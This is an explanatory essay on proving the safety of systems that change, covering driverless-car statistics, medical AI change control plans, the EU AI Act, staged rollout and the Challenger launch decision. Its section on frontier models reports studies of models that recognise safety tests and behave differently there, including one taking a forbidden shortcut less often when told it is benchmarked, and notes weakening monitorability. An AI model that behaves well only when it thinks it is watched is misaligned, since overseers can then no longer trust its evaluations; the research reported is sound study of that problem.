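In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research institute RAND calculated how many miles driverless cars would need to cover without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no deadlier than human drivers. American drivers had a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three the answer is 275 million miles (3 ÷ 0.0000000109). A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

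That is the easiest version of the problem because it assumes that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock also calculated what it would take to measure the death rate to within 20%. If the cars were exactly as deadly as human drivers, this would require observing about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would keep the same fleet busy for about 400 years. Proving that a car is ten times safer than a human driver is harder than proving it is equally safe, and would take 2.75 billion miles without a death.

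Aircraft software faces a much stricter standard. The usual requirement for civil airliners, which Littlewood and Strigini discuss, is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. The size of airline fleets justifies such a low rate. Even at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure. But by the rule of three, showing that software meets the requirement would take 3 billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 340,000 years. Running 1,000 copies in parallel would reduce that to about 340 years.

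Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve the problem, because the returns diminish. Littlewood and Strigini give figures from a command-and-control system that its developers repaired after each failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold, probably because faults that show up often get found first. The many faults that remain each appear very rarely. In some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running. Each repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to be confident that it hasn't is to run the repaired software for a long time. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that no method could validate ultra-high reliability in complex software. They thought combining different kinds of evidence would help, but not enough.

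*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message posted to a system-safety mailing list, argues against Kalra and Paddock that nobody starts from total ignorance. Developers take many precautions before a car goes on the road, so the realistic question is how much safe driving adds to the confidence they already have. The writer still found that strong claims are hard to prove, and that the answer depends heavily on how confident the developers were to begin with.

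How confident people should be in a system after testing depends heavily on how confident they were before. Suppose a system is either bad, failing once in 1,000 uses, or good, almost never failing, and it passes 3,000 tests. Engineers who were 90% sure it was good should now be more than 99% sure. A regulator who was only 10% sure should now be about 69% sure. Both have reasoned correctly from the same tests, but they can reasonably disagree about whether to launch.

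The earlier confidence is therefore worth examining. It can come from design analysis, simulation, or physical limits such as a low top speed, and Waymo's twelve release criteria draw on several such sources. It can also come from optimism. If there is no prior information and every failure rate is treated as equally likely, a system that has run for a year without failing has only an even chance of lasting another year.

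### What 271 million driverless miles show

When Kalra and Paddock did their calculation, the Google fleet that later became Waymo had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. By the end of June 2026, the cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, according to Waymo's published safety data. This is almost exactly the distance in the RAND calculation, but that calculation assumed the cars were involved in no deaths. Waymo does not report deaths as a separate category because it thinks it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison.

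Waymo does have enough miles to compare its injury rate with that of people driving passenger vehicles in the same areas and on the same kinds of road, excluding freeways. It adjusts the human drivers' crash rate to reflect the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and counts its own crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Type of crash | Waymo's crashes | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
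|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Injured pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84–97% |

The counts are approximate because most are worked backwards from Waymo's published reductions. The intervals come from a standard Poisson calculation that treats the human rate as exactly known, so Waymo's own intervals will differ slightly. There were three serious crashes, and chance alone could easily have made it one or seven. But human drivers would have been expected to have 58, so even the pessimistic end of the interval is a reduction of 85%. The cars also appear to injure far fewer pedestrians, so they don't seem to be protecting passengers at pedestrians' expense.

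Waymo's safety figures deserve some suspicion because the company produces them itself. Their method follows a peer-reviewed study by Waymo researchers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), which covered the first 56.7 million rider-only miles. Outsiders can download the data and repeat the analysis.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It compared about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same places. The researchers kept only the crash reports that an ordinary person would probably have made to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. IIHS gives no interval, but the same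 Poisson calculation gives a range of about 59 to 75%. Injury crashes were 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure.

The results varied a lot between cities. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and 35% fewer in San Francisco. It found 4% more in Austin, although the sample there was small. An official in Austin who relied on the overall figure would have been relying mostly on data from other cities.

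Some of the remaining gaps in the evidence are harder to fill with more driving. None of the cities gets much snow, so a good record there is weak evidence of safety in a Minneapolis winter. The comparison is also with the average driver, not with a sober, attentive one. The miles come from many software releases, which Waymo combines because splitting them up would leave too few miles for each. The 95% reduction therefore describes a series of versions and not the one on the road today. Whoever approves an update has to decide whether the earlier evidence still applies.

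The biggest worry is probably a shared fault. Thousands of driverless cars run the same software, so they could all make the same new mistake on the same day, whereas human drivers make their mistakes separately. A record of 271 million miles is strong evidence about ordinary driving, but it can't rule out a bad future update.

IIHS also worries about who will notice if the record gets worse. Companies must report crashes to the federal government, but they don't have to report how far their cars have driven. Only Waymo volunteers its mileage, so outsiders can't calculate the other companies' crash rates.

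### What a model can do when nobody sees it try

Developers of frontier models have no crash record to count, so they depend much more on tests before release. Many of these are capability tests, which check whether a model could do something dangerous if asked.

A capability test gives a lower bound on what a model can do. A model that builds a working cyberattack in the laboratory clearly has the ability, but one that fails may lack it or may have been given clumsy instructions, too few tools or too little time. A more patient attacker may do better than the testers did. This is a good reason for OpenAI's policy of treating a capability threshold as crossed unless it can rule that out.

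Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) show in *EvalDetectBench* how much the instructions matter. They measured whether models can tell a test from real use by showing them 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real conversations and asking which was which. Earlier researchers had picked five questions that worked well for one model, GPT-4.1, and used the same five for every other model. When Li and colleagues instead chose the best questions for each model, some models scored up to 0.08 higher, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The higher scores came from an ability the models already had, which the old questions had failed to bring out.

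A test score can overstate a model's capability, and so fail as a lower bound, if the model has memorised the answers or found a way to cheat the scoring. A success therefore proves capability only once somebody has checked how the model achieved it.

The ability in that study also matters because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Across 12 models, scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial families that Li and colleagues studied. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, Chow (2026) reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American models within a few months.

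A model that recognizes it is being tested could deliberately do badly on a capability test. The result would still be a valid lower bound on its capability, but a very low one. Recognition is more damaging to tests of conduct, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests or respects a restriction, because these tests are meant to show what the model usually does, and the result could be wrong in either direction. The model might behave well because it expects to be graded, or badly because it thinks the scenario is made up and nobody will get hurt.

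In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a test environment that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after the author added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line had almost no effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single environment, but Fable 5.2's drop is so large that it is hard to attribute to chance.

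Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, studied smaller models with public weights. One model refused outright 16.5% of a set of requests when they were worded as real, but only 10.7% when the same tasks were worded as hypothetical. In a second experiment with 35 models, telling a model that the situation was real lowered its average compliance with harmful requests from 18% to about 12%, and telling it that someone would grade the answer lowered compliance to about 13%. If real use has the same effect as the word "real", an ordinary test would make these models look more dangerous than they are.

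Hsu and Arnesen (2026), researchers at OpenAI, found something similar in much more realistic conditions. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* compared how six models acting as agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was being tested made no significant difference. Correctly describing the test's purpose improved its performance a lot, while an incorrect description made it much worse.

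This may help to explain the Fable result, because the line that peralice added mentioned both the benchmark and what it measured. It also suggests that counting how often a model suspects a test is only a partial check, since the model's guess about the test's purpose may matter more. Nayan and colleagues likewise found that a model's skill at detecting tests poorly predicted most of the other effects they measured. Some of this apparent skill was only a reaction to the look of benchmark questions. When the researchers separated a prompt's purpose from its format, several models' accuracy fell to roughly chance.

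A test can become unusable if the model recognises that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said that it was in a test. Recognition is a shared cause that affects every test at once. If a model behaved well in 3,000 tests because it recognised them as tests, the rule of three's 0.1% bound on its failure rate applies only when it recognises that it is being tested.

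One partial remedy is to compare tests with real traffic. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the Beam model mentioned being tested during safety evaluations and during ordinary use. The rates were similar except in tests where users try to trick the model into breaking its rules, where its developer expected a higher rate. The similar rates suggest that the tests are realistic, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with simulated deployment, attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and monitoring during training and real use.

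Monitoring is a sensible addition when tests are unreliable, and once a system is in use, its incident rate can also be compared with the rate that someone accepted. For AI agents, monitoring usually means that a second model reads what the first one does and the reasoning it writes down. This is getting harder too. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before their release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The underlying paper, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers expected. An approver who plans to accept thin test evidence now and rely on monitoring later should therefore ask for evidence that the monitoring works on this particular model.

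### The same tool in a different hospital

Even an honest, large and realistic test can fail to show how a system will perform on a different group of patients. Littlewood and Strigini noted that the same operating system could be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to measure the differences between sites well enough to predict reliability at one from reliability at the other.

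Epic, the largest American supplier of electronic health records, sold hundreds of hospitals a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic's own documents gave accuracy scores of 0.76 to 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Wong and colleagues checked the tool against about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found a score of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021). At the alert level they studied, the tool missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it raised an alert for 18% of all patients.

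Differences like this can arise because one hospital treats sicker patients than another, orders blood tests at different times or records diagnoses differently. The definition of a correct answer can also change, as Wong and colleagues defined sepsis differently from Epic. A buyer can't see any of this in the supplier's headline score.

Many hospitals use predictive models without testing their accuracy on local data. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analysed survey answers collected from 2,425 American hospitals in 2023. About 65% used AI or other predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested a model's accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had tested it for bias. Roughly a quarter of all the hospitals were therefore using models whose accuracy they hadn't tested locally. Hospitals with more money,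 and those that built their own models, were more likely to test, so patients at poorer hospitals were more likely to be treated with the help of an untested model.

The survey is three years old, and practice may well have improved since. It also relied on hospitals' own reports, and a hospital could answer yes after a very small check. But even a small check is worth doing. A hospital that reviews 300 of its own cases and finds no errors can rule out an error rate above about 1%, and a review of that size would easily expose a tool that misses most sepsis cases. To rule out a harm that affects more than one patient in 10,000, the hospital would need 30,000 cases without that harm. Few hospitals could collect that many before the supplier changed the model, so they would have to pool their results, and then the differences between hospitals would matter again.

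## Approving a system that will keep changing

When a supplier replaces a model that a hospital has tested, the hospital's test results describe a version it no longer runs. Whoever approves a system that keeps changing can review every change, approve a limited set of changes in advance, or approve the organisation's process for making changes and let the organisation decide on each one.

Reviewing every change lets someone outside the company see the evidence for each version before anyone uses it, which looks like the safest approach, but it can require a large number of reviews. In the United States, makers of the highest-risk medical devices must generally file a supplement for each change that affects safety or effectiveness. Carvalho (2025), in *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, counts 53,315 supplements for 1,678 approved devices by the end of 2024, or about 32 each. Waiting for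 review delays repairs as well as improvements, and can lead companies to stop changing their products. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that in Europe the cost and paperwork of reassessment often lead manufacturers to sell devices with a static model. A static model avoids the review but can get worse as conditions change, as Bosch's maintenance models did.

Approving the process is the fastest option. An assessor examines how a company collects data, tests new versions and decides on releases, then trusts the company to handle changes that nobody has thought of yet. From 2017 to 2022 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ran a similar pilot that aimed to vet software companies and require less of their individual products. The agency concluded that a full scheme would need a new law. A company with a sound process can still release a bad version, and the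 assessor may hear about it only afterwards. Process approval therefore seems more useful as a condition added to one of the other options than as a replacement for them.

### How the American change plan works

Medical regulators have done most to develop the middle option. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that, under American rules, a device is assessed at one point in time and is expected to stay largely the same. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the original device. The plan lists the changes the manufacturer intends to make later and how it will test each one. A manufacturer that follows its plan can make those changes without applying to the agency again.

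The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts, which the 2025 edition keeps. Hypothetical software that flags suspected fractures on X-rays from three makes of scanner can illustrate how the parts work.

The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer plans, such as retraining the model twice a year on new images and adding a fourth make of scanner. The manufacturer also states what performance it expects, whether staff or software will carry out each change, and whether every hospital will get the same version. A promise to "improve the model over time" would be too vague, because nobody could tell whether a given update fell within it.

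The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will manage its data, retrain the model, and test and release each new version. It also sets the pass marks before any new version exists. For example, the manufacturer could commit to detecting at least 92% of fractures, with false alarms on no more than 10% of healthy X-rays. The FDA wants the test images to be separate from the training images and generally to come from different sites, so that a model can't pass by learning the quirks of one hospital.

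The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change and how the tests deal with those risks. Retraining might improve the results for adults and worsen them for children, whose bones look different on an X-ray. The protocol would then need a separate pass mark for children. According to Carvalho, the assessment should also consider how the changes affect one another and their combined effect.

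Suppose the retrained model detects 93% of fractures and passes every other test. The manufacturer records the change, updates the labelling as the plan requires, and releases the new version. If the model detects only 91%, the manufacturer can keep the old version, because the FDA doesn't count an unused change as a deviation. But it can't lower the pass mark to 90% and release the new version unless the FDA authorises the change, as it must for any revision of the plan.

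The manufacturer also can't use the plan to add lung tumour detection, which isn't on the list. For that, it would have to follow the ordinary rules, which require a new submission for a major change in intended use or any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Selling a device that departs from its plan is generally illegal, and the FDA can seize the product or seek an injunction.

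The guidance also covers continuous learning, in which software changes the model automatically. *AEGIS*, a proposal for supervising medical AI after its release, reports that in practice manufacturers generally lock their devices after authorisation. Most plans therefore probably cover a series of separate releases, and the FDA has yet to show on any significant scale that such plans work for a device that learns while in use.

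### Why few devices have a plan

Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, identified 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 (5.4%) had a change plan. Dabek and colleagues call this a possible missed opportunity to improve devices and conclude that there must be barriers nobody has identified yet.

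Their study drew on FDA databases, which record what the agency authorised, but not how many manufacturers considered a plan and decided against it, how many proposed one and dropped it during review, or why. Some manufacturers may not intend to make any change big enough to need the FDA's permission, in which case low use is harmless. Others may not know what they will want to change. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* makes this point about innovative devices, and if it is the main reason, better guidance won't help much. Manufacturers may also be put off by the cost of writing and defending a plan for changes they may never make.

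Timing probably explains part of the result. The FDA published its final guidance only in December 2024, two-thirds of the way through the period. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a review that runs to April 2026, found 34 radiology AI devices with plans, 22 of which the FDA cleared in 2025 alone. Counts like these are slightly uncertain, because the FDA's database and its published summaries did not match for nine of the 34.

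Hospitals can't always find out what a plan allows. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 90% of the 43 plans had a public list of modifications, 83% a public test protocol and 72% a public impact assessment. The FDA expects all three, so the missing parts may exist but be confidential. Among plans that explained how users would learn of a change, 70% relied on labelling or instructions for use, which a busy radiologist is unlikely to reread, and only 30% on contacting customers directly. The radiology review also found no public summary that described continuous monitoring or specified how far performance must fall before the manufacturer retrains the model.

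### Europe's rule on substantial modification

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, for high-risk systems such as those used in hiring or as safety parts of regulated products. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". A change is substantial if the first assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). That paper is from CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft.

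For systems that keep learning after release, the Act exempts changes from reassessment if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. This resembles the American change plan. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the description must be. CERRE observes that providers face a strategic choice about how broadly to define the first assessment. A broad description means fewer reassessments later, which gives providers a reason to choose one.

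One of CERRE's examples is a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. If the retailer starts using it to judge staff for promotion and adds a feature that analyses video recordings, it has probably modified the system substantially. That would make it the provider of the new system, with a provider's legal duties. But the retailer might only use a setting the vendor supplied to lower the score needed for the shortlist, which changes who gets interviews but not the code or the training data. Or the vendor might replace the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one. Whether either change is substantial depends partly on what the first assessment anticipated. CERRE wants the Commission to publish examples of changes that are substantial and changes that are not.

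Updating one system can also cause harm through another system that hasn't changed. CERRE describes a hospital where System A scores patients' risk before surgery and System C monitors them afterwards, using tighter alarm limits for patients whom System A scored as high risk. Under a change plan, the supplier of System A recalibrates it on newer patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people but slightly changes what its scores mean. System C's supplier validated it on the old scores, so it may now respond too late to some patients. This could happen even if both suppliers followed the rules. The hospital may be the only party that can see the whole chain of systems, so it should test them together after any one of them is updated.

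The high-risk duties do not apply yet because the EU postponed them in July 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the extra burden on companies to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

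High-risk systems already on the market are exempt unless their design changes significantly, according to Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published*. This helps companies that can't rebuild everything at once, but it also gives them a reason to avoid redesigning an old system even when a redesign would make it safer.

### Freezing a model, limiting it, or deciding when to look again

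Aviation regulators have mostly kept AI that learns during operation out of aircraft. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models that engineers train beforehand and freeze, and leaves learning in operation for later. The US Federal Aviation Administration's AI roadmap from the same year also separates "learned" AI, which is static, from "learning" AI, which changes in use. Under this approach, a retrained model is a design change, and the developer needs new evidence before an airline can fly with it.

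Aircraft engineers also use run-time assurance for components they can't fully verify. A simple monitor tracks the complex component and switches control to a well-tested backup if the aircraft approaches a limit, such as a minimum height. The approver mainly has to trust the monitor and the backup, which stay fixed, so the learning component can change with less risk. This works well when engineers can express danger as a number and the backup can keep the aircraft safe. A prescribing chatbot could have a similar block on forbidden drugs, but nobody can write an equally simple limit for an unwise prescription renewal.

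OpenAI reassesses models both on certain dates and after certain events. For models covered by the EU's AI Act, it keeps a model report that documents its risk assessment and safeguards, and updates the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting the risks no longer holds. Its examples are further training that materially changes what the model can do, new uses or integrations that materially increase the risk, and a serious incident. OpenAI may also run lighter tests between full assessments, for instance when it releases an updated model.

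Other organisations would benefit from copying the rule that new integrations trigger a review. A company that connects an unchanged model to its email and payment systems may add more risk than a developer who retrains it.

OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last report, if a more capable model is due in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's code of practice. The exception for an upcoming release is the weakest, because the old model may stay in use long after the new one arrives. The exception for unchanged capabilities should not cover a run of small changes that add up to a material one, because OpenAI compares the model with the last report rather than the last version, although each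 new report resets the comparison.

### Ten updates, each slightly worse

Suppose a hospital approves a diagnostic tool that is right in 94% of cases. The hospital allows an update only if it is no more than 0.5 percentage points less accurate than the version it replaces. The supplier then releases ten updates, each exactly 0.5 points less accurate than the version before it.

94% − (10 × 0.5) = 89%

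| Version | Accuracy | Loss from previous version | Loss from original | Passes the hospital's rule? | Within 0.5 points of the original? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | – | – | – | – |
| Update 1 | 93.5% | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Update 2 | 93.0% | 0.5 | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Update 5 | 91.5% | 0.5 | 2.5 | Yes | No |
| Update 10 | 89.0% | 0.5 | 5.0 | Yes | No |

Every update follows the rule, yet the tool now makes 11 mistakes per 100 cases instead of 6, or 5,000 extra mistakes over 100,000 patients. Official incident reports might not reveal the problem either. *AEGIS* notes that the FDA's adverse event database can't capture gradual degradation because degradation of this kind isn't a reportable event.

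A fixed baseline prevents this. The hospital compares every version with the one it originally approved, so no update may score below 93.5%. The first update passes, but the second fails, and the supplier has to recover the lost accuracy before it can release anything else.

The supplier may not know that its tool is getting worse, because small losses are hard to detect. If testers run two equally accurate versions on separate sets of 2,000 cases, the scores will differ by at least 0.75 points about a third of the time by chance alone. Testers therefore can't reliably distinguish a real loss of 0.5 points from chance, although they could easily detect a loss of five points from the original.

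American law contains a partial version of this safeguard. Most AI devices reach the market because the manufacturer shows that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. If the older device has a change plan, the manufacturer must compare its new device with the version that the FDA authorised before any changes under the plan. However, once the FDA clears a changed version in a later submission, other manufacturers can use that version for comparison, so the baseline can move with each new clearance.

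Fibresolve is software that helps doctors diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that an update under the software's change plan had to reach the same fixed targets as the original device for sensitivity and specificity, the shares of people with and without the disease whom it classifies correctly. For subgroups of patients, the update had to pass a statistical test showing it was "non-inferior" to the previous version, which usually allows a small loss. Subgroups also need a fixed baseline, because if the manufacturer repeated that comparison over ten updates, one group could steadily lose accuracy while the overall figures stayed above target.

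The baseline can become outdated. If the hospital's patients change and the original version would now score only 90%, an update that scores 92% is an improvement but still misses the 93.5% mark. The hospital can detect the original version's decline by running it on current patients. The hospital should probably install the update if it means to keep using the tool. But the tool no longer meets the standard the hospital approved it under, so someone has to decide again whether to use it at all. The hospital also needs fresh test cases from time to time, because a supplier that adjusts ten versions to the same cases will end up with a model that does well on those cases but not necessarily on others.

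### When old evidence still counts

*Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* warns hospitals against assuming that evidence for one version of a model supports a modified one. But repeating every test after each change would waste evidence that still applies. CERRE notes that under the EU's general guidance on product rules, companies need not repeat tests on aspects of a product that a modification does not affect.

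That principle is easy to apply to a new screen layout, which may create new ways to misread a chatbot's answers but leaves its drug-interaction tests valid. It is much harder to apply to retraining, which can alter weights throughout the model. Nobody can tell from the weights which abilities stayed the same, but engineers can run both versions on the same cases and see where their answers differ.

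Let d be the share of cases in which the new version makes a different decision, and q the share of those changed decisions that are harmful. Where the two versions agree, the new one can do no more harm than the old one did, so

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + d × q

Suppose the old version of a renewal chatbot passed 30,000 independent checks with no harmful renewals, which puts its rate below 0.01% at 95% confidence. Engineers run both versions on 120,000 past requests, and the decisions differ in 600 of them, so d is 0.5%. Doctors review those 600 and find nothing harmful in the new decisions. By the rule of three, q is below 0.5%. The new version's failure rate is then at most about

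0.01% + (0.5% × 0.5%) = 0.0125%

The doctors had to read 600 cases instead of 30,000. The result is a little less certain because either of the two bounds could be wrong, but the combined confidence is still at least 90%.

The method assumes that future requests will resemble past ones and that engineers can tell when two decisions are the same. They can do this for "renew" and "refer to a doctor", but less easily for a long conversation. The bound also grows with every update. If the company compares each version only with its predecessor, ten updates like this one would raise the bound to 0.035%, even if no version was worse, so at some point the company has to run another large test.

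### Staged rollout and stop rules

Some faults appear only in real use, so companies often release an update to a few people first. They may start in shadow mode, in which the new version processes real requests but users receive only the old version's answers. The update then goes to perhaps 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone, with checks between the steps. Waymo caps the miles a new release may drive for a similar reason.

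CERRE describes two common forms of early release. In an A/B test, the company sends randomly chosen users to the new version and compares their results with everyone else's. In a private preview, it lets selected business customers try the system first. A preview may reveal specialised problems, but an A/B test gives a fairer comparison, because customers who volunteer for a preview may be unusually skilled or tolerant. Either could trigger the AI Act's duties. The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not "testing in real-world conditions". The Act provides a regulated route for such tests of high-risk systems, but CERRE found no equivalent for general-purpose models.

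A stop rule sets out in advance which results will halt a rollout, so that nobody has to argue about it midway. Some events, such as a single renewal of a controlled substance, should halt it immediately. For errors that the old version also makes, the company has to set a threshold.

Suppose the old version makes one harmful error in every 1,000 cases, and the first stage of the rollout covers 2,000 cases. The company should expect about two harmful errors. If it halts the rollout at six, an equally safe update would cause a false alarm less than 2% of the time, but the company would miss an update with three times the error rate about 45% of the time. If the stage covers 10,000 cases and the company halts at 18 errors, false alarms remain below 2%, and it would catch that update about 99% of the time. It would still miss an update with twice the error rate about 30% of the time.

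The stage also has to last long enough for the harm to appear. An unwise 90-day renewal may take weeks to put someone in hospital, so a three-day stage could miss the harm however many patients it included. The company must also look for errors itself, because a stop rule based on complaints will miss patients who never learn that the software caused their illness.

### What rollback can and cannot undo

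Rollback means returning to an earlier version, as OpenAI did when it withdrew a GPT-4o update in 2025. Developers of locked systems need this option too. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a study that linked 60 of 950 AI devices to 182 recalls, about 43% of which came within a year of authorisation.

To roll back quickly, a company has to keep the old version in working order, along with its settings and instructions, and practise switching to it. If the company rents its model, the supplier may have already retired the old one. Stored memory can also cause problems. If the new version has spent a month writing notes about patients, the old version will start reading those notes, which nobody has tested it with. Restoring last month's memory avoids this but might delete a newly reported allergy. In CERRE's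 hospital, restoring the old System A would again change the scores that reach System C, so the staff would have to recheck both systems.

Rollback also doesn't undo decisions the system has already made. Patients will keep taking the pills from a bad renewal until someone contacts them, and the company can find those patients only if it logged which version handled each request. If a faulty hiring tool rejected an applicant, the job may already be filled. If an AI agent emails confidential records to a stranger, restoring its previous version won't get them back, and a developer who publishes a model's weights can't recall copies that others have downloaded.

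When a harm is permanent, an approver should give little weight to the ability to roll back an update. Protection has to come earlier, from a smaller first stage or a person who checks each action before it takes effect. In the rollout with a limit of 18 errors, an update three times as dangerous as the old version would typically reach the limit after about 6,000 cases. The stop rule would have worked as intended, but 18 people would have been harmed, about 12 more than under the old version.

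## Technical sign-off and the authority to accept risk

Before that rollout began, a statistician could calculate how reliably a limit of 18 errors would catch a dangerous update, but the company could not calculate whether it was right to expose patients to those errors. Technical sign-off is a specialist's statement of which tests or analyses the team carried out and what they show. Risk acceptance is a decision to proceed despite a stated residual risk, made by someone with the authority to do so. If a form has only a single box marked "approved", nobody can tell after an accident whether the person who ticked it was confirming the technical findings, accepting the risk, or both.

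### What each signature means

Suppose a company wants to launch a new version of a prescription chatbot. In the sign-off, the engineer could state that the version made no harmful renewals in 3,000 independent cases, so its rate of harmful renewals is probably below 0.1%, and that only 40 of the cases involved kidney disease. In accepting the risk, the director could state that the company will run this version for 10,000 renewals, knowing that about ten harmful ones would be consistent with the tests. The director could give as the reason that patients now wait nine days for a doctor and some run out of pills.

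The engineer is wrong if the 3,000 cases were really 30 patients' cases reworded. The director could be wrong even with every number right, for example if a nurse could clear the backlog at little cost. A reviewer needs statistics to check the engineer's work and knowledge of the company's other options to check the director's.

One reason to give technical sign-off and risk acceptance to different people is that the jobs require different knowledge and authority. The engineer knows how the tests went, but she doesn't control the budget for extra doctors and has no authority over the patients. The director has both powers but may know little about the tests. Incentives are another reason. A director whose bonus depends on the launch will tend to read an unclear result as a pass, and if he also writes the test report, nobody else will learn that the result was unclear. If the engineer writes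 it, the director can still launch, but he can't edit the report to hide the unclear result.

The arrangement also gives each of them an excuse. If a patient ends up in hospital, the engineer can say she only reported the results, and the director can say the experts signed off. Both would be telling the truth, but the company would have launched a system that nobody had claimed was safe enough.

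A company can make these excuses harder to use. It can require the engineer to recommend for or against the launch and to list what the tests did not cover. It can also require the director to describe the remaining risk in his own words before he signs, with a number such as "about ten patients", so that he can't later claim he expected none.

A harder problem is that the engineer makes decisions about risk when she prepares the evidence. If she reports at 99% confidence instead of 95%, the bound rises from 0.1% to about 0.15%. If she counts only hospital stays as harm, the report leaves out dizzy spells. The director should settle these choices with her before the tests, much as the people who approve Waymo's releases first approve the targets. Otherwise she makes part of his decision for him, and he may not notice.

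### The night before Challenger

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between sections of the boosters, and the engineers feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to seal them. The O-rings had been at 53°F on the coldest launch so far. Thiokol recommended waiting until they were at least that warm, but the temperature was forecast to fall well below freezing overnight.

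Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center objected strongly, and Thiokol's team left the call to confer. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol executive there, told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then agreed to recommend launching. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, had kept arguing against launching, but the managers didn't poll the engineers. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the new recommendation, so another manager signed it in Utah. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and all seven crew members died.

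Managers are entitled to go ahead against engineering advice, provided they have the authority and know what they are accepting. Before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's managers changed the advice, though people often summarise this as managers ignoring engineers. NASA's top launch officials therefore had a recommendation to launch from the manufacturer, and the presidential commission that investigated the accident found that these officials didn't know Thiokol had originally recommended against it. Neither the crew nor anyone with the authority to risk the shuttle knowingly accepted this risk.

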